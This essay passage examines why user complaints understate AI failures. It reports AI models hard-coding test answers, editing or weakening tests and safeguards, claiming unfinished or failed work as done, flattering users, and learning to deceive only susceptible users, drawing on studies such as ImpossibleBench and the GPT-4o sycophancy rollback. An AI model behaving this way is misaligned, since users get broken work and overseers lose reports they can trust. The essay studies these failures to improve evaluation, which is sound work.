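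A false report of finished work concerns what the assistant tells the user, whatever the code looks like. If the assistant admits that it stored three answers because it couldn't find a general method, the code is special-cased but the report is honest. If it says the sort is finished, the report is false, even though the tests do pass. (If it says it ran the tests and didn't, that is also a false tool claim.)

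### From merge to bug report

Suppose the function ends up in a public library's software, where it is supposed to sort overdue loans by due date. The program sends 50 reminders a day, starting at the top of the list. In March, the assistant writes the function as part of a 600-line change. The tests pass, a colleague skims the change, and the programmer merges it into the shared code. Nothing goes wrong, because the library's database already supplies the loans sorted by due date.

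In August, the library moves to a new database that lists loans alphabetically by borrower. People whose names come late in the alphabet stop getting reminders, and in October one of them complains about a large fine. A librarian reports that some reminders aren't going out. Another programmer spends a morning on the problem, at first suspecting the new database, before finding the sorting function and replacing it with Python's built-in sort.

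By this point, little connects the bug with the model. The borrower knew only about the fine, and the librarian's report doesn't mention sorting. The project's version history lists the programmer who made the change in March, but not necessarily the assistant she used. She may have forgotten which model it was, or deleted the conversation. Her colleague could guess from the three stored answers that an AI wrote the function, but he has fixed the problem and has other work to do.

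Some tools preserve the connection. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) used Entire.io, which saves a programmer's sessions with coding agents and links them, line by line, to the resulting code. The second programmer could use such a record to trace October's bug to a particular conversation in March, but only if the first programmer had installed the tool.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

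Anthropic documented this behaviour in February 2025, in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In coding tools such as Claude Code, the model occasionally returned the values the tests expected instead of solving the problem, and it sometimes changed the tests. This typically happened after several general solutions had failed. The model often added a comment such as "special case for test XYZ", so a user who read the code had a fair chance of noticing.

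Anthropic attributed the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, but user testing didn't reveal it. Anthropic reduced the behavior before release but didn't eliminate it.

According to Anthropic, the testers missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use and appeared mostly after repeated attempts at particular kinds of programming task. This explanation is simpler than shared misjudgement. Anthropic gave no rate, but if the behaviour occurred in one session in 1,000, the chance that 500 test sessions included even one case would be only 39%, however carefully the testers read the code. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lack of complaints can be misleading, but weak evidence that users judge code as graders do.

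Anthropic advised companies that build on the model to tell it explicitly to write general solutions. It also suggested watching for long cycles of editing and testing, comments that mention tests, and unexpected changes to test files.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Special-casing is hard to count in ordinary tasks because somebody has to judge whether each program that passes the tests also does what the task asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by using a language model to alter the tests in two public benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task, and no program could pass them without violating it.

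In a one-off task, a single expected value is wrong. For example, the description specifies a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. In a conflicting task, two tests require different results for the same input. The instructions are to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts it, so a model whose program passes has broken them.

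GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. Among the tasks based on SWE-bench, which come from real faults in large software projects, it passed 76% of the one-off ones and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the same conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases to satisfy the tests, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 once created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Opus 4.1 had to make database software use a new setting, but a test required the old one. It kept the old setting and called this "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, which was checking the transcripts for cheating, accepted the explanation, and a busy reviewer might have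 done the same.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, its rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and flag the task for a person. The same option changed Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken, and some didn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the correct solution failed the altered tests, but it would also fail a test file that can't run. Repairing such a file is easier to justify than special-casing, so the SWE-bench rates may overstate deliberate cheating.

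Newer figures come from Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, who gave three Claude models the LiveCodeBench tasks.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Share of all impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

The models special-cased the tests in every one of these passes. None left an edited test behind, although the set-up allowed editing. Sonnet's 43% on one-off tasks (39 of 90) can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 2.9%, because Sonnet had tools and GPT-5 had none. Instructions again had a large effect. On 60 of the one-off tasks, Sonnet's passes fell from 22 to 6 when a sentence in its instructions said that a person would review the work, and to 1 when a sentence told it not to special-case tests.

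Ghosh collected 55 special-cased programs, including those from runs in which the instructions mentioned an AI reviewer. In 16 of them, the model wrote the special case into its first version, before it had run any test. The special-cased programs also didn't follow longer streaks of failed tests than the other programs did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically special-cased only after repeated failures, so a user who watched for those, as Anthropic advised, might have caught it, but the same user would miss many of the cases Ghosh collected.

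Other benchmarks from 2026 test for similar behaviour without impossible tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that tried each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The researchers treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but accidental overfitting would also produce a gap, so it can't show how much of the bad code was special-cased.

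*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places solutions and held-out tests within an agent's reach as traps in a suite of 89 tasks, and records when the agent opens them. Each recorded case is genuine cheating, but the benchmark misses every other kind, so its rates are minimum estimates.

### Unfinished work reported as done

A model can also fail at a task and say that it succeeded. In August 2025, OpenAI published a coding-deception test for GPT-5 thinking. The tasks contained obstacles the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access or far too much work to finish. o3 gave deceptive replies 47% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5 thinking.

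OpenAI had trained GPT-5 thinking on tasks of this kind and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. It did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. The result suggests that training can reduce false reports when the grader knows the task is impossible. A user who sets an ordinary task usually doesn't know whether it can be completed, and neither does a rater who sees only the finished answer.

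OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which the company took conversations typical of recent use, had the new model rewrite the last reply and automatically labelled the results for deception. Users seldom set impossible tasks on purpose, so these estimates can't show whether the 17% has risen or fallen.

Ghosh's study has the more recent evidence on coding, though for another company's models. After each task, the model had to write a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. It disclosed the special case in all 55 programs that had one. In one report, it wrote that the tests passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Without that requirement, Sonnet and Opus disclosed nothing in any of their 52 cases, and Haiku did so in two of its three.

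Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no text to the user, so they didn't make a false statement. But a user who saw only the passing tests would have had the same wrong belief. Asking the model for a report takes little effort and seems well worth doing. It may work less well outside this experiment, because these were small puzzles with one obviously wrong test. In a change of several hundred lines, the model might leave the special case out of its summary, or the user might not read that far.

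### What programmers catch in real sessions

Programmers often object to an agent's work. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects and used language models to label the users' messages. In Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Across all the agents, users kept only 59.4% of the agent-written code in the versions they saved. But people also discard code that works, for example because they change their minds, so neither figure measures how many failures users caught.

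*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined such objections more closely in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies partly overlap. GPT-5.4 picked out episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded almost half of these as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts read a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

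In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640, the agent misreported its own work. Typically it said that a feature worked or that the tests had passed, and the user's next message showed otherwise. The study has no separate category for code that special-cases its tests, so it doesn't show how often programmers caught such code.

Agents fixed the problem after an objection in 91% of the episodes that had a visible resolution, and corrected themselves in only 3%. These figures don't prove that users find nearly all the problems that get caught, because the gap mostly results from how Tang and colleagues selected episodes. They counted an episode only if the programmer had objected, which excluded problems that the agent fixed before anyone complained and problems that nobody noticed.

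The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than honest reports. But this growth in share isn't statistically significant within command-line tools alone or code editors alone. Some of it may reflect the growing use of command-line tools, where misreporting accounts for 26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in editors. The fall in episodes per message could mean that agents failed less often, or that programmers noticed a smaller share of the failures.

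The security results in SWE-chat come closer to showing what programmers miss. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after a change. Changes introduced 0.12 weaknesses per 1,000 lines when people had written all the code themselves, and 0.47 when agents had written more than 99% of it. Users also kept more of the agent's code in these agent-written sessions (65.0%) than in sessions where they shared the writing (55.9%).

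Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more of the code because it was better or because they checked it less. The security figures make the second explanation more likely but don't prove it, because some of Semgrep's warnings may be false alarms, and a programmer may knowingly accept a weakness in a small private tool.

Transluce, the lab that tested o3, looked for failures whether or not the user had objected. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), it had Claude Opus 5 judge 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. An agent "oversold" its work if a reasonable user would have thought it more complete or better checked than the session record showed. GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged each case that Claude had marked as severe. Agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and seriously weakened a test, review or other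 safeguard without permission in 1.9%.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved them all as the user's decisions. The user, who had never seen a question, soon asked where the answers had come from. As with o3's imaginary phone calls, the user could tell from personal knowledge that the claim was false.

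Transluce instructed its judge to assess whether overselling occurred and how serious it was, but not whether the user noticed. No study of real sessions appears to have separated the failures that programmers noticed from those they missed. Researchers could start by checking whether the user objected after each case that a judge like Transluce's found. They would also have to follow the code after the session ended, because the conversation log can't include bugs reported months later.

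## From noticing a failure to reporting it

The programmer who replaced the library's sorting function noticed a failure, but the assistant's developer never heard about it. The fourth premise is that users report only a small share of the errors they notice. The report rate, the share of actual failures that reach the developer as usable complaints, depends on how often users notice failures and how often they report them.

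### Five steps to a usable complaint

To report a bad answer usefully, a user has to notice it, blame the model instead of herself, decide that a report is worth the effort, find a way to send one, and include enough detail for somebody to act on. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the failures that remain after the previous step.

| Step | Share that gets past it | Left of 10,000 failures |
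|---|---|---|
| The user notices the failure | 30% | 3,000 |
| She blames the model | 80% | 2,400 |
| She thinks a report worth the effort | 10% | 240 |
| She finds a way to send it | 50% | 120 |
| She gives enough detail | 50% | 60 |

Users report 60 of the 10,000 failures (0.6%), or 2% of the 3,000 they notice. A button prominent enough for everyone to find would double usable complaints to 120. But even if every user who noticed a failure sent a perfect report, the developer would hear about only 3,000 of the 10,000.

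Users can misjudge whether the model caused a failure. A home cook whose cake sinks may suspect her oven before the model's recipe, while another user may blame the model for a badly worded question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the quality of prompts that led to complaints with that of randomly chosen prompts. In Chatbot Arena conversations, the prompts that led to complaints were slightly worse. They found no such difference in WildChat, a collection of logs from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

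Deciding that a report is worth the effort is probably the hardest step. By the time a user could report the failure, she has often rephrased the question and got a better answer, and any fix will mostly help other people. Reporting can also be risky. Microsoft says that IT administrators at a workplace or school can view feedback on its Copilot assistant, including the user's name and samples of the content. An employee who asked Copilot how to word a grievance against her manager therefore has a good reason not to report a bad answer.

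How users report a failure depends on the product. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the method every ChatGPT user had in May 2023, which was to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and then type comments in a text box. Microsoft says companies that build assistants in Copilot Studio get thumbs buttons by default but can turn them off. A passenger misled by an airline's chatbot would complain to the airline, which might not tell the company that trained the model.

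Many of the reports users do send contain too little detail. A thumbs-down under an answer with 20 factual claims doesn't identify the false one. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people struggle to give chatbots feedback, says earlier work found that thumbs and short replies are noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer.

A clear objection may still be of little help to other users. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed matters of taste from the objections in real conversations, their model judged only 47.9% of them relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's judgments marked 86% as correct.

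### How often users react at all

Developers rarely publish how often users click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined the messages programmers typed to a coding assistant called Cider Chat for signs of satisfaction or frustration. About 8% of conversations contained either, and thumbs ratings were much rarer. Extremely negative messages made up about 0.2% of turns.

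Public chat logs give higher figures, but these vary widely with the definition of feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) examined 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations, using scoring rules that GPT-4 had derived from conversations users had rated thumbs up or down. About 12.8% of the conversations contained a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Of the 628,467 messages, 4.4% expressed dissatisfaction and 1.3% satisfaction.

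*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such WildChat conversations, almost four times the share in *WildFeedback*. It also treats rephrased questions and requests for missing information as feedback, so asking for a label on a chart's vertical axis counts as negative feedback. Some of these messages point to a failure, but others only add something the user forgot to mention.

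Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first for feedback in just over 100 conversations, using the same broad definition. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, compared with 43 of 74 in Chatbot Arena. Praise was rare in both. The Arena share is probably too high because those conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had labelled for feedback, and 34 WildChat conversations are too few for a precise estimate.

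The hand labels also show that automated counts can miss most of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. So for every 100 messages it flagged, about 170 messages in the data contained feedback (61.1 / 0.359).

None of these methods can detect a reaction from someone who reads one answer and leaves. In the Arena collection, conversations average two turns, while those with feedback average 5.5. The studies also don't include a count of the models' failures, so they don't show what share of failures users object to. If 4.4% of messages express dissatisfaction, users may be objecting to nearly every bad answer or to one in ten.

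The fourth premise therefore looks stronger for buttons and forms than for conversation. A developer who searches the logs for objections will find many more than one who waits for complaints, and will depend less on the few people who click. OpenAI relied on such clicks when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for GPT-4o. But even a perfect search of the logs would find objections only from users who had noticed something wrong.

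### Goods that a buyer cannot judge after use

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term and added it to an existing classification of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the older classes with petrol, which drivers already know; clothes, which shoppers can inspect before paying; and wine, which drinkers find out about by drinking it.

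Car repairs are credence goods. After a repair, the driver can tell whether the car runs, but not whether it needed all the new parts. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) describe this as knowing that a service was sufficient without knowing that it was necessary. An earlier survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), mentions a second worry, that the customer has paid for a service the expert never provided.

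That second worry closely matches a false tool claim. The traveller can find out that the 10:40 ferry sails, but not whether the assistant looked it up. A recipe is more like wine, since the cook finds out how good it is by eating the result. An invented reference falls in between, because whether the student discovers the problem depends on whether they look the reference up.

In markets for credence goods, satisfied customers are weak evidence of good service. Chiu and Karni cite a 1993 study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations on average than doctors and their relatives. Doctors may differ from other patients in other ways, but the gap suggests that some operations were unnecessary. A patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation has no obvious reason to complain, and may even be grateful.

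The comparison fails because the motives differ. In Darby and Karni's account, the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the repair, so he profits from unnecessary work. An assistant earns nothing by pretending to have searched, and even if its training rewarded the pretence, the developer may not have intended that. The mechanic also knows which parts the car needed, whereas the developer knows no more than the student about Halvorsen and Pike until somebody looks them up.

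Checking an AI answer also often takes little effort. A second medical opinion may require another invasive procedure, but searching a library catalogue takes a minute. Many of a model's errors therefore resemble credence goods only until someone checks them, and a tool that checked references automatically would expose them.

### Side effects that doctors do not report

Many countries have a system for doctors and other health workers to report suspected side effects of drugs. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, covered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the results of intensive data collection. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

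Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In the five general practice studies that compared them, a median of 95% of all side effects went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median was 95% even for the more serious ones. In nineteen other studies that each looked for specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

These figures may include failures to notice as well as failures to report, because a doctor may not have recognised the reaction as a side effect. A better test of the fourth premise is a reaction that is hard to overlook, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that counted 674 episodes over six years, only 4% of which were reported to the national monitoring programme. At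 one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of the severe skin reactions among 81 patients. Severe skin reactions are easy to see in either country, so the difference probably has more to do with local reporting practice than with noticing.

Some health workers get stuck at the fourth step because they don't know how to report. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, Hailu and Mohammed (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that 34.15% of health professionals didn't know the procedure. If even health professionals can be unaware of their reporting system, many chatbot users have probably never thought about what happens to a thumbs-down.

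The 94% comes from medicine, and the figure for AI could be higher or lower. Health workers are trained to recognise side effects, and reporting them is part of the job. Chat users have no such training or role, so they should report less often. But a click takes a second, far less time than a medical report, which should raise their report rate.

A side effect also tends to bring the patient back to the doctor, whereas an invented reference gives the user no similar prompt to report it. A drug stays the same for decades, so even a low report rate eventually yields enough reports to be useful. A developer may replace a chat model within months, before many reports of a rare failure have arrived.

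### The subjects of 705 bug reports

Complaints can also give the wrong impression of which failures are common. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied reports by people who run or adapt the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen on their own equipment. They started with 5,302 entries from the models' official issue trackers on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept 705 confirmed failures.

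In 61.1% of these reports, the program had crashed. Faults in the computing environment, such as incompatible versions of software libraries, caused 320 of the 705 failures (45.4%, although the paper prints 45.7%). Users' settings or misuse caused about another 25%.

Only 239 reports concerned wrong behaviour, and nearly all of those described something that a user could see at a glance. In 225 of them, the generated text was bad. The main types were:

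- nonsense or garbled text (94 reports);
- endless repetition (46);
- mishandled control markers (28);
- answers that broke off early (19);
- ignored instructions, such as a reply in the wrong language (15);
- failures to switch properly into a reasoning mode (6).

That leaves 17 reports. Even if all of them were about plausible but false answers, these would make up only 2.4% of the 705.

Plausible false answers were probably much more common in these models than in the reports about them. The researchers searched for words such as "error", "crash" and "slow", which a user reporting a made-up reference might not have used. They then removed general questions and kept only failures they could confirm. They couldn't include false answers that users believed, because nobody would have reported them.

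Chat users would also report different things. They don't install graphics drivers or choose memory settings, so they can't cause most of these crashes. If a driver fails at the developer's data centre, chat users see an outage, and the developer probably knows about it before they do. Yu and colleagues argue that their findings are relevant to closed models too, because these have similar designs and run on similar software. That is plausible for the engineers who operate closed models, but much less so for the public.

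The reports also changed as the software became more reliable. The share about wrong behaviour rose from 20.8% to 40.1% between Qwen and Qwen2.5, and from 14.0% to 29.4% between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Fixing crashes may explain the rise, even if the newer models gave no worse answers, because users can't report wrong answers from a model they can't start.

### Fewer complaints from a worse model

These two biases, in the number and kind of failures reported, can together make a worse model look better. In an invented example, a developer replaces model A with model B. Users notice 80% of visible failures and 5% of hidden ones, and report 2% of the failures they notice.

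| Per 100,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hidden failures | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All failures | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Visible failures noticed | 800 | 400 |
| Hidden failures noticed | 50 | 150 |
| Complaints | 17 | 11 |

The failure rate rises from 2% to 3.5%, but complaints fall by about a third. In model A, half of the failures are hidden, but only one complaint in 17 is about a hidden failure.

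Under these assumptions, one visible failure produces as many complaints as 16 hidden ones (80% / 5%). After removing 500 visible failures, the developer could add up to 8,000 hidden ones before complaints rose above their old level. Hidden failures could have made up 9% of Model B's answers and still drawn only 17 complaints.

More data doesn't solve this. With 100,000 answers, the difference between 17 complaints about model A and 11 about model B could easily be chance. With 10 million, the developer would receive about 1,700 and 1,100, and could be almost certain that complaints had fallen. But it would still be wrong if it concluded that the model had improved.

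The result depends on the share of hidden failures that users notice. If they noticed 20%, each model would draw 20 complaints, and above 20% model B would draw more. Where users routinely run the code or look up the source, the worse model may therefore draw more complaints.

Sorting complaints by subject helps more than collecting more of them. Complaints about hidden failures rise from one to three per 100,000 answers, matching the threefold rise in the failures. A developer with enough traffic could count complaints about invented references separately and see the increase that is hidden in the total.

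This works only if users keep noticing and reporting the same share of hidden failures. If model B's inventions were also more convincing, so that users noticed 1.5% of them instead of 5%, complaints about hidden failures would fall from 1 to 0.9 per 100,000 answers, even though there were three times as many failures.

### When a lack of complaints is good evidence

A lack of complaints is good evidence against a failure that would have produced many. If users complain independently, the chance of receiving no complaints is e^(−n), where n is the expected number. As before, n is the number of failures multiplied by the share that users notice and the share of those that they report.

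Suppose the developer wants to know whether a new version stops halfway through 1% of its answers. This is a visible failure, so with the same rates as before, 100,000 answers should produce 1,000 × 80% × 2% = 16 complaints. The chance of receiving none would be about one in nine million, so if nobody complains, the developer can be confident that the fault is much rarer than 1%.

If the model instead invented a reference in 1% of its answers, the developer should expect 1,000 × 5% × 2% = 1 complaint. The developer would receive none 37% of the time, so it could learn little from a lack of complaints.

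A very large number of users can make up for a low report rate. Over 10 million answers, the same rate of invented references should produce about 100 complaints, so receiving none would be strong evidence that the model wasn't inventing that many. But users may notice far fewer than 5% of false tool claims. If they noticed one in 10,000, false claims in 1% of 10 million answers would produce an average of 0.2 complaints, and the developer would receive none about 82% of the time.

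All of this assumes the developer knows roughly what share of failures users notice and report. It can estimate this for visible failures from faults it has found in its own logs. For example, if a server fault cut off 5,000 answers and 70 users complained, the report rate for that kind of failure was about 1.4%. That figure would be a reasonable guide to other cut-off answers, but not to invented references. For those, the developer needs a count that doesn't depend on users, such as one made by experts who review sampled conversations.

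The developer also has to wait long enough for reports to arrive. Users who report a garbled answer do so within hours, but nobody complained about the library's sorting function for seven months.

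## When users rate a failure highly

The developer doesn't hear about a failure that nobody reports, and if users click thumbs-up on it, the developer also has evidence that the answer was good.

Users can easily rate sycophancy highly. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that puts winning approval ahead of accuracy or the user's interest. Suppose a woman shows an assistant her plan for a café, and the budget leaves out the rent. If the assistant calls the plan brilliant, it is being sycophantic. The same praise would be correct if the plan were sound, so nobody can identify sycophancy from the wording alone. A reply can also be sycophantic without containing a false statement, as when the assistant praises the menu, which is good, and never mentions the rent.

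### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and released the update, then withdrew it within days.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

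A small change in weights can have this effect. As an invented example, suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main reward and the thumbs reward, with a share w for thumbs. For the café plan, a frank reply scores 0.1 higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 0.3 lower on the thumbs reward:

frank − flattering = (1 − w) × 0.1 − w × 0.3 = 0.1 − 0.4w

Training favours the frank reply if w is below 25% and the flattering one if it is above. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

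Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release process did not test for it. It trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

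The update lasted only a few days. The dates below come from OpenAI, Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) and Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reached all users |
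| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users posted complaints and screenshots. On Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman called the model "too sycophant-y", and that night OpenAI changed its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman said that free users had the earlier version back |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its detailed account |

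In one screenshot, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged them. Another user claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT reassured them. The blogger Tim Urban asked ChatGPT for feedback on his manuscript and joked that he now felt like Mark Twain.

OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. It doesn't say how much it learned from its own data and how much from the public posts.

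### Good ratings and angry posts

The test users and the people who complained may both have been reporting their reactions accurately. Nolan quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. An A/B test could miss that dislike if it ended before users got tired of the praise.

Most users may instead have kept liking the new version while a small minority hated it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 had posted a complaint, there would have been 5,000 posts, which is plenty for a public scandal. At the same rate, tests with 50,000 users each (an assumed figure) would produce on average one complaint for every two tests. The public complaints therefore don't prove that the average ratings were wrong about the majority.

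Who rates an answer also matters. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A paid rater has no reason to want a stranger's café plan to be brilliant, but the woman who wrote it does. Users therefore judge differently from paid raters, as critics of the second premise would expect, but in this case they are the worse judges.

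Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict clicks, and that GPT-4o over-optimized against it. Users click to rate one answer without comparing it to another, so it is hard to tell whether a user liked the answer or was just in a good mood.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the tests over its expert testers. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was also surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. Lambert is more sympathetic, because models often seem odd during development and relying on an impression feels risky. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it's hard to know how much weight their warning deserved. The company has since committed to blocking a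 release over such doubts even when the A/B test looks good.

### What made the flattery easy to notice

Users complained quickly because the model's manner had changed. Millions of people who used ChatGPT every day could all compare its replies with those of the previous week. They needed no expert knowledge to see the flattery, which was also funny, and a screenshot was enough to show it to others.

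The three behaviours discussed earlier mostly lack these features.

| Behaviour | Can users see it in the reply? | Do many users see the same thing at once? | Does a screenshot prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Confident fabrication | Rarely | No, because the inventions differ | No, somebody has to look the item up |
| False tool claim | Only if it is absurd | Sometimes | Only if it is absurd |
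| Test special-casing | Only if they read the code | No, because the tasks differ | Yes, if the trick is short |

Of the cases described earlier, o3's imaginary phone calls come closest to the flattery in these respects.

A user would also struggle to notice a change in how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose an update doubles the rate of invented references from 1% to 2%. Someone who asks for 50 references a year would then get an average of one invented reference a year instead of one every two years. Even if she checked every reference, she couldn't tell from her own experience that the model had become worse.

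Public complaints also seem better at exposing a sudden increase in sycophancy than a steady level of it. In August 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5's main model with the latest GPT-4o on real traffic. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The rollback had removed April's increase, but GPT-4o was still sycophantic three to four times as often as the new model.

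On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, and it doesn't say whether the same grader produced both sets of scores. If it did, the score could have improved partly because the model adapted to that grader.

### An earlier experiment with simulated users

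Researchers had warned of such rewards about five months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's replies, and training made the replies with good ratings more likely.

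The team tried four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage drug abuse, theft and violence.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.
- When users wanted to book a trip, the booking tool always failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

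In the booking experiment, user ratings directly taught the model to make false claims about its tool use. The simulated users couldn't see the tool's error message, so they rewarded these claims and tended to punish honest reports of the failure. Sometimes the model instead talked users out of the trip or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

At first, the team made every simulated user respond well to harmful replies. It then reduced the share of these susceptible users in the therapy-style conversations to as little as 2%. The model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged only them, giving the rest proper advice. It did this even when the descriptions of the susceptible users didn't call them gullible.

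Such behaviour can raise an average rating slightly while harming a few people badly. In an invented example, 80% of ordinary users approve of the model's advice, but only 40% of the susceptible 2% do. Overall approval is 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 40% = 79.2%. If the model learns to tell the susceptible users what they want to hear and their approval rises to 95%, overall approval rises to 80.3%, which a developer who looked only at the average would see as a small improvement.

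Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and in the version with 2% susceptible users, there was no difference.

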